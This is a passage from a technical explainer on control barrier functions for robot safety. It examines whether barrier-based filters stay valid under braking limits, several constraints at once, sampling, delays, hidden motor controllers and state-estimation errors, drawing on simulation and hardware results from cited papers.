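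But the model's stopping time and sensor error both come from a finite number of measurements. The proven guarantee would also fail when the camera does not detect the sleeve. Koopman's indicators are meant to catch such a fault early, for example by counting how often one sensor detects a hand that another misses.

An operator can also act on a warning before anyone is hurt. In May 2026, *Data* reports, Waymo paused its freeway service to correct how its cars handled construction sites. Federal records contained no Waymo crash related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the crash count there would have given the company no reason to stop.

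## Whether the robot can always stop in time

A barrier proof covers every state in its model only if, at each state, some command within the limits of the motors and brakes satisfies the barrier condition. The theorem assumes that such a command exists, because it starts from a valid control barrier function. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that researchers often don't check this assumption and so assume the safety they claim to prove.

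### An assumption presented as a theorem

Kim, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, illustrates the problem with a deliberately empty theorem. If some controller keeps a robot inside a set from any starting point in that set, then a robot that starts in the set stays in it under that controller. The conclusion only repeats the assumption. Kim imagines a robot touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light, with brakes that can change its speed by only 1 m/s each second. Even this robot is "safe" by the theorem if we assume that it has such a controller.

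Kim finds that in many robotics arguments, researchers state the barrier theorem for a general class of robots, choose a function such as the distance to an obstacle, put it into a quadratic program and conclude that the robot is safe. But the distance is only a candidate barrier. Wherever the robot has no permitted command, the quadratic program has no solution and the theorem does not apply.

For the robot to always be able to stop in time, each command must do more than satisfy the hard safety constraint. It must also leave the robot in a state where the next optimization program, and every one after it, has a solution. Control engineers call this second property *recursive feasibility*.

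Other specialists report the same gap. *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (2021) observed that many papers prove safety from barrier constraints, but fewer examine whether a robot can always satisfy them. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) says that unverified candidates "abound". Both papers give impressions rather than counts, and both offer their own verification methods.

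### Braking towards a wall

The bench arm's stopping condition also applies to a robot approaching a wall. If p is its distance from the wall, v its speed and a its greatest deceleration, it can stop in time only if

p ≥ v²/2a

A robot that can brake at 5 m/s² and is 1 m from the wall can stop before hitting it only if its speed is at most about 3.2 m/s. The candidate h = p does not include speed, so a robot moving at 10 m/s at the same distance also counts as safe, even though it needs 10 m to stop.

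A high-order barrier takes speed into account. With both gains equal to α, it allows the states where

ψ = αp − v ≥ 0

Let b be the deceleration. Since p' = −v and v' = −b, the rate of change of ψ is b − αv. The filter's requirement, ψ' ≥ −αψ, then becomes

b ≥ 2αv − α²p

At any given speed, this demand is greatest at the shortest distance the barrier allows, p = v/α. Substituting that distance gives

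b ≥ αv

The barrier is therefore valid only if αv ≤ a at every speed v the robot can reach, so no positive gain α works for a robot with no top speed.

The UR3 arm moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 1.25 m/s², so its gain can be at most 2.5 per second. In the earlier example, a gain of 2 required more braking than the arm could supply because the robot was moving at 1 m/s. A speed limit of 0.5 m/s would reduce the maximum braking required to 1 m/s², which the arm can supply. Kim recommends restricting the states in which one claims the robot is safe, and a certified speed limit is a practical way to do that.

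The filter makes the robot slower than it needs to be. Even with the highest valid gain, the filter starts braking at four times the distance the robot needs to stop. If a robot can brake at 5 m/s² and reach 5 m/s, its gain can be at most 1 per second. The robot then has to slow to 1 m/s by 1 m from the wall, although it could stop within that distance from 3.2 m/s.

### Kim's simulations

Kim tested high-order barriers on a simulated disc-shaped robot that could accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². It crossed a 10-by-10-metre area with ten round obstacles in random positions. He ran 100 trials for each combination of gain and top speed. The table gives the share of trials that ended in a collision, with αv in brackets.

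| Gain α (per second) | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (1) | 0% (2) | 0% (3) | 0% (4) | 0% (5) |
| 2 | 0% (2) | 0% (4) | 0% (6) | 0% (8) | 0% (10) |
| 3 | 0% (3) | 31% (6) | 33% (9) | 32% (12) | 30% (15) |
| 4 | 17% (4) | 68% (8) | 68% (12) | 63% (16) | 60% (20) |
| 5 | 50% (5) | 80% (10) | 82% (15) | 77% (20) | 74% (25) |

If the braking rule predicted collisions perfectly, they would occur only where αv is above 5. This is true of 20 of the 25 settings.

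At a gain of 2 and top speeds of 3 to 5 m/s, the robot never collided even though αv was too high, probably because it seldom met the worst case. If it approaches a single obstacle head-on from far away, the filter starts braking early, and the required deceleration peaks at αv/e, about 37% of αv. At 5 m/s that is 3.7 m/s², which the brakes can supply. The filter would require the full 10 m/s² if the robot were 2.5 m from an obstacle and still moving at 5 m/s. This could happen if, for instance, someone had just pushed a cart into its path, but Kim's obstacles were stationary.

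A setting with no collisions can therefore still be invalid. Kim says that a collision proves a setting invalid, but that his clean results do not prove any setting valid. As with the deep-fryer tests, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3% after 100 clean trials. Kim adds that published demonstrations typically run 10 to 100 trials.

The opposite mismatch, in which the robot collides even though its gain satisfies the rule, is harder to explain. At 1 m/s, gains of 4 and 5 satisfy the rule, yet the robot collided in 17% and 50% of trials. The rule covers one obstacle straight ahead, while Kim's robot had ten around it and could update its command only every 0.01 seconds. Even so, a robot that can stop within 10 cm should not hit something in half its trials. In theory, a robot that starts in the allowed region cannot collide while its quadratic program has a solution, but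 the program lacked one in at most 8% of trials at any setting, too few to explain these collisions. So the simulations are good evidence that a badly chosen gain can make a barrier useless, but weak evidence for any exact threshold.

Kim also tried a naive filter, which required only that the robot be clear of obstacles two time steps ahead. The robot collided in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on its top speed. At 3 m/s it travels 6 cm in two steps but needs 90 cm to stop.

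### Robots without inertia

Two other simulated robots never collided, whether they used the naive filter or a barrier at any of the five gains. One was a point that moves at exactly the commanded speed, and the other was a three-link arm whose joints do the same.

A robot without inertia stops immediately when the command is zero. Kim calls a system *passively safe* if it stays safe when the controller commands nothing. Among stationary obstacles, any filter that can command zero will keep such a robot safe, so a successful test gives almost no evidence about the barrier. He objects in particular to papers that state a theorem for robots with inertia but test it on a model without any.

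This weakens the evidence from the deep-fryer robot. Singletary and colleagues' filter also computed speed commands among stationary objects, so a simple distance check might have avoided collisions in all 100 runs too. Their proof allows for inertia, but it assumes that the arm approaches the commanded speed at a given rate, which requires the arm to brake hard enough. In the earlier example, where the error starts at 0.4 m/s and decays at 10 per second, the arm must at first decelerate at 4 m/s², more than three times what the UR3 can manage.

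Tests among moving people are more demanding, because stopping may not be enough to avoid a collision. In Kim's simulated crowds, robots without inertia, which could stop instantly, sometimes collided even when a barrier filter was running.

### Barriers that allow for weak brakes

Control theorists have developed several ways to find a set of states that a robot with limited brakes can stay in. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, start with a candidate h and discard states until they reach such a set. For each state, they calculate

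b₁(x) = min over allowed u of [h'(x, u) + α₀(h(x))]

where α₀ is an increasing function that the designer chooses. If b₁ is zero or more, even the worst permitted command cannot make h fall too fast. As long as the robot stays among these states, it cannot cross the edge where h = 0. To keep it there, they apply the same calculation to b₁, and repeat until some permitted command satisfies the barrier condition at every remaining state.

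In a cruise-control simulation, a car had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front and could brake at no more than a quarter of g. An ordinary barrier filter started braking after 5.0 seconds, reached the brake limit at 5.9 seconds and broke the distance constraint. The input-constrained barrier started braking after 2.9 seconds and kept the car within the constraint.

It is hard to choose functions such as α₀ and to check the result. Agrawal and Panagou say they chose theirs arbitrarily. To check them, they used standard optimization software to search for the state where the barrier condition held by the smallest margin, and the margin it found was still positive. But the problem is non-convex, so such software can miss a worse state. *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a check that can show that a candidate is invalid but not that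 it is valid.

For the robot and the wall, a suitable function is easy to find. Replacing αp with √(2ap) gives

ψ = √(2ap) − v

This barrier allows exactly the states from which the robot can stop, and never requires more deceleration than a. However, it lets the robot wait until it needs full braking, which leaves no margin if the floor is wet. Its slope also becomes infinite at the wall, so it doesn't meet the theorem's smoothness conditions there.

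#### Simulating a backup manoeuvre

An engineer can build the barrier from a fallback manoeuvre instead of searching for a formula. The designers of the X-62A's filter used a level turn. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) sets out the general method. The engineer chooses a *backup set*, in which every state satisfies the constraint, and a backup controller that keeps the robot in that set without exceeding its input limits.

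3. Choose the command closest to the nominal one for which the simulated path still satisfies the constraint and still ends in the backup set.

For the bench arm, the backup controller is full braking and the backup set is every position in which the arm is at rest and clear of the hand. With T = 0.4 seconds and speeds up to 0.5 m/s, the method permits every state from which the arm can stop in time. With suitable gains, the quadratic program always has a solution because the backup command is allowed. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes this as inheriting feasibility from the backup controller.

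The method also suits machines with many joints, because the computer simulates one path instead of examining every state. But someone still has to prove that the backup controller keeps the robot in the backup set. Gacsi and colleagues say that earlier work usually relied on physical intuition and did not always verify this. So Kim's objection applies to the backup controller instead of the barrier.

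For an arm at rest, the proof requires little more than brakes that can hold the arm's weight. The proof is much harder for a car braking with ice under only its left wheels, which Gacsi and colleagues study. Braking as hard as possible on both sides would spin the car. They use a backup set small enough that the backup controller never reaches the brakes' limits inside it. They prove that the controller keeps a simplified model of the car in that set if the driver's steering changes slowly, and they test the method only in simulation.

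A small backup set makes the robot cautious. Simulating further ahead permits more states but takes more computing. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) enlarges the backup set itself, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) allows for errors in the robot's estimate of its own state. The computer usually checks the simulated path only at separate instants, and Gacsi and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps between checks may affect the guarantee.

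### Computing the largest safe set

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* finds the largest safe set without requiring anyone to guess a barrier or a backup manoeuvre. It gives each state a value,

V(x) = max over all control strategies of [the smallest margin the robot will ever have]

For the bench arm, the margin is the distance d to a stationary hand. When the arm is moving toward the hand at speed v, the best strategy is to brake fully. If its maximum deceleration is a, the gap left when it stops is V = d − v²/(2a). If V is negative, no controller can prevent a collision.

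The standard method divides the possible states into a grid and solves an equation for V on it. Weekly and Bayen (2026) report in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* that solving it typically took minutes to hours, so engineers did it in advance. Their program solves a problem with four state variables in 16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. A robot modeled with four state variables could therefore recompute its safe set continually as conditions changed.

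The grid in the four-variable problem had 31 points per variable, or about 920,000 cells. A six-joint arm has twelve variables, so a grid with the same spacing would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ cells. At the same speed per cell, the calculation would take more than 400 years.

Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 variables. But a network can label an unsafe state as safe. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tests this with a simulated ten-variable drone among spherical obstacles. Depending on the surroundings, between 0.004% and 0.16% of runs ended in a collision with the paper's own method, compared with between 0.10%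 and 13.2% with an older method, DeepReach. Even the lowest of these rates, one run in 25,000, is a measured failure rate and not a proof that the robot can always stop.

*Sum-of-squares programming* can prove the barrier condition without checking a grid of states. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1², so it is positive for every x. If a computer can rewrite the barrier condition as a sum of squares, the condition holds at every state.

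However, as Agrawal and Panagou note, this requires the robot's equations and constraints to be polynomials, but an arm's equations contain sines and cosines. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree eight, the matrix has 15 rows with two variables and 1,820 with twelve. Pond and Hale (2022), in *Fast Verification of Control Barrier Functions via Linear Programming*, reduce the work by considering only some sums of squares, so their method may fail to confirm a valid barrier.

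*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by specialists in both reachability and barrier functions, recommends classical methods when a robot has few state variables and known equations, and learned methods when it has many state variables. For a six-joint arm next to a person, braking along the planned path is easier to verify than a neural network. Relying on braking makes the robot move more slowly than the largest safe set would allow, but engineers can measure how well the brakes work.

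### Several constraints at once

Two valid barriers can still demand incompatible commands. Suppose a robot that takes speed commands stands between a person and a wall. The person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, and the robot can escape only by backing towards the wall. Let h₁ and h₂ be its distances from the person and the wall, less the required margins, and let u be its speed towards the person. With a gain of 2 per second, the constraints are

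u ≤ 2h₁ − 1.6 and u ≥ −2h₂

If h₁ is 0.4 m and h₂ is 0.3 m, the first constraint requires the robot to retreat at 0.8 m/s or more, while the second limits its retreat to 0.6 m/s. No command satisfies both, although the robot still has room on each side. A gain of 5 would remove the conflict temporarily, but if the person keeps walking, the robot will run out of space whatever the gain.

Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, say that such conflicts are difficult to rule out in general and propose a way to check for them before the robot runs. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes using several barriers under input limits as an open problem.

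Solutions exist for particular cases. In *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, Breeden and Panagou (2022) present a method for designing each barrier separately, then ensuring that the robot can stay in the region where all the barriers hold. They demonstrate it in a simulation of a system that controls its orientation. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that certain combinations of upper and lower limits never conflict, but the proof assumes that commands can be any size. For the robot between the person and the wall, such a proof would not show whether the motors could carry out the command.

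## Whether the guarantee survives sampling, delay and closed controllers

Even if the motors can carry out every command that a barrier requires, the guarantee may not hold on a real robot, because the proof assumes that everything changes continuously. A robot's computer reads the sensors at intervals and often passes its commands to a servo loop that another company wrote. Gurriet (2020), in the California Institute of Technology doctoral thesis *Applied Safety Critical Control*, asks what must be true of the machine for the guarantee to apply. He observes that engineers use very little of control theory's work on safety and mostly set their margins by experience or rule of thumb.

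### The system and its model

Gurriet distinguishes the *system*, meaning the values that perfect instruments would record, from the *model*, a mathematical description of how those values change. An ordinary model gives one rate of change for each state and input. Gurriet's models give a set of possible rates, F(x, u), and a model is *valid* if the real rate always lies in that set:

x' ∈ F(x, u)

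A guarantee proved for every motion that a valid model allows also holds for the machine. A model in which the bench arm brakes at exactly 1.25 m/s² is almost certainly wrong. A model in which it brakes at between 1.0 and 1.3 m/s² may well be valid, but the filter then has to use 1.0 m/s², which increases the stopping distance at 0.5 m/s from 10 cm to 12.5 cm. A wider range is more likely to be valid, but it makes the robot more cautious.

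Only measurement can show that a model is valid, and never with certainty. Gurriet writes that "we cannot prove anything about reality". Designers also choose part of the range of conditions the model must cover. They measure an aircraft's drag in a wind tunnel, but they set the range of winds by deciding in what weather it may fly. An integrator can likewise set a maximum payload for a robot arm.

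Gurriet adds three assumptions. The true state must lie within a known distance of the estimate, which depends on the sensors. The input the motors deliver must lie within a known distance of the command. The control program must run at a fixed rate, with a known delay between measuring the state and applying the command. He tested his filters on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, and varied its mass and the rate of its control loop to show when it stayed safe.

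### Between two samples

A digital filter measures the state, computes a command and holds it until the next step. It has checked the barrier condition only for the instant of the measurement. Take the robot that must stay 0.3 m from a stationary person and may approach at a speed of αh, where h is the distance it has left. If it holds that speed for a step of length Δt, then

h at the next step = h − αh·Δt = (1 − αΔt)·h

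The robot's distance from its limit stays non-negative only if the gain α times the time step Δt is at most 1. With a gain of 10 per second and a step of 0.2 seconds, a robot 10 cm from its limit moves toward it at 1 m/s and ends the step 10 cm beyond it. With a gain of 2 per second, any step up to half a second is safe.

Many robots update their commands hundreds of times a second, so sampling might seem a minor problem. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024), describe a case in which a standard filter failed at 1,000 updates a second. They simulated a system with a position x₁ and a speed x₂, using equations fitted to data from a real quadrotor, and chose the barrier

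h = 1 − 1.31x₁² − 4x₂²

The command changes the speed, x₂, and its effect on h' is proportional to x₂. When the speed is zero, the command has no immediate effect on h, so every command satisfies the barrier condition and the filter passes the nominal one unchanged. But the quadrotor still accelerates, and by the next step it may be moving towards the edge of the set. When the speed is close to zero, the formula for the filter's correction divides by a very small number, so the correction can be very large.

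In the simulation, the nominal controller always commanded −0.1. Near zero speed, the filter's command swung between −3.20 and 2.04, up to 32 times the size of the nominal command, and the state left the safe set.

The failure is partly due to the choice of h. The definition of a control barrier function that Brunke and colleagues use requires the command to affect h' at every state, and this h does not meet that requirement. They warn that the requirement is often difficult to check, and nobody had verified this candidate barrier.

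#### Three remedies

They propose three remedies, each of which kept the simulated system inside its safe set:

- **Follow a backup controller.** The filter's objective gets an extra penalty for departing from a known safe controller. The penalty grows as the command's effect on h' shrinks, so the filter follows the safe controller where it would otherwise be inactive. This costs almost no computing time, but the safe controller must be able to move the robot out of those states, or it will stay in charge forever.
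- **Rotate the safe set.** The designer turns the ellipse, by 30 degrees in this case, so that the filter is inactive only where the nominal controller does no harm. The rotated function may no longer be a valid barrier and needs checking again.
- **Use flat sides.** Several linear constraints replace the ellipse, and the designer chooses each so that the command always affects it. The new set gives up a large part of the old one.

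Brunke and colleagues then flew a 33-gram quadrotor whose nominal controller commanded slightly too little thrust to hover, so it sank towards the floor. The filter updated only about six times a second. With the standard filter, the commanded thrust swung between 14% below and 37% above hovering thrust, and the quadrotor left the safe set. With the backup controller, it stayed inside and the swings shrank to about 2% of hovering thrust. Rotating the set eliminated the swings. When the set had flat sides, the quadrotor briefly left this new, smaller set but stayed inside the original one. The paper shows one flight for each remedy, which is enough to demonstrate the fault but gives little evidence of how reliably the remedies work.

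#### Allowing for the gap between samples

A designer can also tighten the barrier condition to cover the whole step. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, do this with a bound M on the second derivative of h. After a time t within the step,

h(t) ≥ h + h'·t − ½Mt²

where h and h' are the values at the start of the step. The right-hand side is a downward-opening parabola, so if it is non-negative at both ends of the step, it is non-negative throughout. With a constant gain α, the filter has to ensure that

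h' ≥ −h·(1 − e^(−αΔt))/Δt + ½MΔt

As Δt shrinks to zero, this becomes the ordinary condition h' ≥ −αh.

Suppose the person 0.8 m from the robot is standing still but could accelerate at up to 5 m/s², so M is 5. With a gain of 2, the ordinary condition permits an approach at 1.0 m/s. The tightened condition permits 0.97 m/s if the filter runs 100 times a second and 0.66 m/s if it runs ten times a second. The slower filter also keeps the robot about 14 cm further from the person than the constraint requires, and the faster one about 1 cm.

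Liu and colleagues extend the method to constraints that need high-order barriers and test it on a simulated wheeled robot. Because several tightened constraints may conflict, they also offer a version that lets the program relax each one by an amount that they argue preserves the guarantee.

### When the command arrives late

The formula for speed and separation monitoring accounts for the time between a measurement and the robot's response, but the ordinary barrier condition does not. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm before it responds, and a filter that uses the ordinary condition leaves out that distance.

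If the delay is known, the filter can predict the robot's state when the command arrives. It runs the model forward from the measured state, using the commands it has already sent. It then applies the barrier condition to the predicted state. The usual theorem holds for this state because it responds to the new command without delay. The guarantee also requires the commands already sent to be safe, since the filter can no longer change them.

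*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car with a 1.2-second delay in its commands. It starts at 20 m/s, 105 metres behind a car travelling at 14 m/s, so the gap shrinks by about 7 metres before a command takes effect. A filter that ignored the delay broke both the distance constraint and the acceleration limit, while one that used prediction to account for the delay kept to both.

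When Kiss and colleagues set the assumed delay to 0.6 seconds, half the true value, the car broke the distance constraint again. Adding a margin restored safety. The margin is largest at the edge of the safe set and shrinks with distance from it, so it hardly affects a car that is far from danger. The car stays in the safe set as long as the effect of the prediction error is smaller than the margin allows for. If the effect is larger, the guarantee is weaker, and the car stays within a somewhat larger set.

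An engineer who doesn't know the delay may still know an upper limit on it. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, apply the barrier condition several steps ahead, as if the robot would hold the present command until then. In their simulation, a body that obeys acceleration commands stayed within its position and speed limits whenever the filter looked further ahead than the delay. But the real controller chooses a new command at every step, so the proof doesn't quite describe the system that runs. The method also applies only to linear models, so it doesn't cover an arm's full equations of motion.

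#### Where to put the filter in a network

Some robots receive their plans from a distant computer, which has more processing power but sees only delayed measurements. *Where to Put Safety?* (Beger, Chen and Hirche, 2026) compares a safety filter on the robot with barrier constraints inside the remote planner. Beger, Chen and Hirche simulated a three-jointed arm that had to pass two obstacles, with the planner sending commands 20 times a second. They ran each arrangement 50 times at each delay. The table gives the share of runs in which the arm kept its required distance.

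| Delay | Filter on the robot | Constraints in the planner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms, all known | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| 150 ms, including up to 50 ms unknown | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 300 ms, all known | 96% | 72% | 100% |
| 300 ms, including up to 50 ms unknown | 100% | 64% | 100% |

In total, the planner's constraints failed in 41 of 200 runs and the robot's own filter failed in three. The planner must predict across the whole delay, and each predicted step adds to the error. Beger and colleagues derive how much disturbance each arrangement can tolerate. If errors neither grow nor shrink by themselves and the barrier value can fall by at most half in a step, then with a known delay of three steps the planner can tolerate only about 18% as much disturbance as the local filter, even for the first step it plans. With a delay of six steps, this falls to 10%.

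The local filter was safer than the planner, but its motion was less smooth. Because it worked only one step ahead, it typically let the arm come within a few hundredths of a millimetre of the required distance and then corrected sharply. The largest jump in its commanded torques in a typical run was about 4 newton-metres, compared with less than 0.5 for the planner. Using both gave smoother motion and no failures. In that design the planner may relax its constraints when it cannot satisfy them, because the local filter is applied last. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and nobody has yet tried the design on a real arm.

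### Arms that hide their motor control

Most of the filters described so far choose a speed or torque and assume the robot delivers it. Commercial arms often accept only position or speed commands, and manufacturers don't give customers access to the loop that turns these into motor torque, partly for product safety. The filter's designer then has to rely on a controller they cannot inspect.

For the robot approaching a person, suppose that the true speed exceeds the commanded speed by e. The barrier condition then guarantees only

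h' ≥ −αh − e

and h can fall as low as −e/α. With a gain of 2 and a speed error of 0.1 m/s, the robot can end up 5 cm closer than the constraint allows. A gain of 10 would reduce this to 1 cm, but a higher gain also needs stronger brakes and a faster control loop.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Disturbance Compensation for Safe Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems with Closed Architecture*, estimate the error while the arm moves. Their model of each joint is deliberately crude:

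joint acceleration = b × (speed command) + f

The number b is a rough estimate of how strongly the joint responds. Everything else goes into f, including gravity, friction, the payload, any outside push and the hidden controller's actions. An *observer*, a small program that runs beside the controller, predicts the joint's speed from this equation, compares it with the measured speed and corrects its estimate of f. The controller uses the estimate to follow its path more closely. The safety filter uses it in the barrier condition and subtracts a margin for the largest possible error in the estimate.

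The team tested this on the first three joints of a PUMA 500, an industrial arm, at 1,000 updates a second. They set up the inner controller themselves and treated it as unknown, so they did not test a manufacturer's sealed software. This controller alone could not follow the test path. With the observer, the root-mean-square error was 2.3 and 2.4 mm in the two horizontal directions and 15.5 mm vertically. The vertical error fell to 4.0 mm when the inner controller compensated for gravity.

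The estimate of b can be quite wrong before the arm becomes unstable. The joint error stayed below 0.2 radians when the assumed motor-control gain was anywhere from 0.6 to 10 times the true one, but the arm became unstable at half the true gain. An error of 0.2 radians is not small, since it shifts a point half a metre from the joint by 10 cm.

In the safety tests, Zhang and colleagues attached payloads of 1, 1.5 and 2 kg to the arm and set up an imaginary wall that it must not cross.

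| What the filter used | Closest approach to the wall |
|---|---|
| Crude model, ignoring f | 5.9 mm short of it |
| Model and estimate of f | 0.4 mm past it |
| Model, estimate and error margin | 26.1 mm short of it |

The crude filter seems to do better here than the filter with the estimate, presumably because the neglected forces happened to hold the arm back. In two other tests, those forces pushed the arm towards the boundary, and the crude filter let it cross while the filter with the estimate did not. One test added a constant extra voltage to the waist motor, and in the other, gravity pulled the arm towards an imaginary floor.

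Only the filter with the error margin has a proof, and it reduces the working space by 26 mm, compared with 57 mm for an earlier observer-based method. Zhang and colleagues advise engineers to leave the margin out if the arm already behaves well without it. This may be sensible for an imaginary wall, but it gives up the guarantee.

The margin depends on how fast f can change, and the team took that rate from recorded experiments. A payload that slips off or a sudden collision could change f much faster. With the observer settings used on the PUMA, the estimate would need about 60 milliseconds to come within 5% of a sudden new value, and an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 6 cm in that time.

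### What the margins add up to

Each of these problems can be remedied by keeping the robot further from danger. The next table adds up the allowances for the bench arm, which moves at 0.5 m/s and must be at rest before contact. Each row includes the allowances above it. The heavier load reduces the arm's deceleration from 1.25 to 1.04 m/s², assuming the motors' torque stays the same. Worn brakes or a change in friction could have a similar effect.

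| Allowance | Gap needed, hand at rest | Gap needed, hand reaching at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 m | 0.90 m |
| 10 ms between samples | 0.11 m | 0.93 m |
| 100 ms delay | 0.16 m | 1.18 m |
| Load 20% heavier than modelled | 0.18 m | 1.36 m |
| Arm 10% faster than commanded | 0.21 m | 1.48 m |

The allowances add 11 cm if the hand is at rest and 58 cm if it is reaching for the arm, because a reaching hand keeps moving while the arm is stopping. Errors in locating the hand would add more. The worst cases are added together because a hard constraint must hold even when they all happen at once, which is rare.

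Kiss and colleagues show that adding a margin for prediction errors to each of two constraints can also make them conflict, even if a controller could always satisfy both without the margins. In a space as tight as the deep-fryer robot's, a margin like the PUMA arm's 26 mm could block the path to the fryer.

Slowing the bench arm shrinks most of the allowances, but not the 22 cm that a reaching hand covers in the 0.11 seconds before the arm starts to brake. While a hand is within that distance, the arm cannot move at all.

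## Whether the robot knows its own state and where people are

The bench arm can keep its distance from a hand only if its computer has the hand's position. The barrier theorem takes the state x as given, but a real robot has to estimate it. An arm bolted to a bench can estimate its own posture very accurately from sensors in its joints. A drone or wheeled robot has no fixed reference like the bench. Many track their own movement from camera images and motion sensors, a method called *visual-inertial odometry*, and the error grows until a satellite fix or something similar corrects it. Any robot has to find people with sensors that can give the wrong position or miss someone completely.

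### Barrier functions outdoors

In *“Provably Safe” in the Wild*, Ho, Shih and colleagues (2020) tested a barrier filter outdoors on a quadrotor that estimated its state from camera images and did all its computing on board. It failed to maintain safety in 4 of 16 field tests. They give three main reasons, each of which breaks a condition of the theorem: sudden errors in the state estimate, outside disturbances that the model left out, and a delay between commanding an acceleration and getting it.

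This was an early workshop study with few flights. Given 4 failures in 16 flights, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52%.

Some later tests went better, partly because the sensing was easier. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) reports a filter that enforced a virtual fence on a remotely piloted drone at over 100 km/h. The fence was a set of coordinates, so the drone needed to know its own position but did not have to detect anything. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) describes a harder test in which the filter had to sense real obstacles. In a hallway, the filter steered a robot around them and stopped it in front of the last one. In a forest, an operator deliberately tried to steer into tree trunks, and the filter prevented the collisions. But tree trunks do not move, so the robot can still stop if it detects one late.

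### When the size of the error is known

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* tightens the barrier condition to allow for errors in the estimated state. In the earlier example, with a gain of 2 per second, a robot that must stay 0.3 m from a stationary person may approach at 1.0 m/s when the measured gap is 0.8 m. If the measurement could be wrong by up to δ, the true h could be smaller by δ, and the limit becomes

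u ≤ α(measured h − δ)

With δ = 0.1 m, the robot may approach at up to 0.8 m/s. It stops at a measured gap of 0.4 m, so the true gap is at least 0.3 m.

For most robots the subtraction is larger, because an error in the state estimate also makes the filter predict a command's effect incorrectly. If the possible error is too large, no command satisfies the condition. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) point out in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* that some systems have an ordinary barrier function but no measurement-robust one.

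The original method worked in a test on a Segway with a stereo camera. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) describes a learned version for the Go2, a four-legged robot. The team shifted the robot's position estimate 15 cm to one side, and drift also made the estimate lag behind the true position by up to 18% of the distance travelled. With a standard barrier, the robot hit an obstacle. With the learned allowance, it avoided both obstacles in a run from a similar starting point. The team had set the allowance to cover both the shift and the drift, so the experiment shows that an allowance of the right size works, but an engineer still has to find that size.

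### When the size of the error is unknown

Nanayakkara and co-authors propose a robust barrier that an engineer can build without knowing how large the error will be. The filter must satisfy

h' ≥ −αh + γ₁y + γ₂y²

Here y measures how strongly the command affects h, and γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numbers that the engineer chooses.

The proof treats an error in the state as an error in the command. Suppose the filter's command differs by at most D from the one it would have chosen with the true state. Then h' can be at most yD lower than intended. If D is no larger than γ₁, the extra terms cover the whole loss and the robot stays in its safe set. If D is larger, the uncovered part is (D − γ₁)y − γ₂y², which can never exceed (D − γ₁)²/4γ₂. The robot then stays in a slightly larger set, where

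h ≥ −(D − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂)

In the example, y is 1 and an error of 10 cm changes the command by 0.2 m/s, so γ₁ = 0.2 is enough. If the error is actually 20 cm and γ₂ is 0.5, the robot comes at most 1 cm closer than the constraint allows.

An engineer can therefore switch the filter on without a figure for the error, but needs that figure to say how close the robot might come to a person. The existence of an ordinary barrier guarantees that of a robust one only if commands can be any size, which limited brakes rule out. When commands are limited, Nanayakkara and colleagues advise starting with small values of γ₁ and γ₂ and raising them until the robot has enough margin or reaches its limits. Values that are too large make the command react sharply to tiny changes in the estimate, which reduces the error that the robot can tolerate. They can also make the robot too cautious. In a simulated corridor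 with γ₁ and γ₂ both at 2, it stayed near the middle instead of following its route.

*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) tested robust barriers on a tracked robot that used visual-inertial odometry. The robot had to pass two obstacles on a raised concrete platform without driving off the edge.

| How the filter set γ₁ and γ₂ | What the robot did |
|---|---|
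| Both zero | Fell off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds |
| Constant | Stayed safe, but braked early and strayed further from its route |
| Smaller when far from the edge of the safe set | Broke the constraint |
| Recalculated from the current uncertainty | Stayed safe and closest to its route |

The filter that used smaller values away from the edge had been safe in simulation, where the error had a fixed limit. On the real robot, the uncertainty changed over time, and the filter did not account for this.

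The most successful version took its measure of uncertainty from the odometry software's 95% confidence interval, so the method again relies on a figure for the error. Even if these intervals are accurate, the true position is outside them 5% of the time, whereas the theorem assumes that the error never exceeds its limit.

#### Braking from an uncertain state

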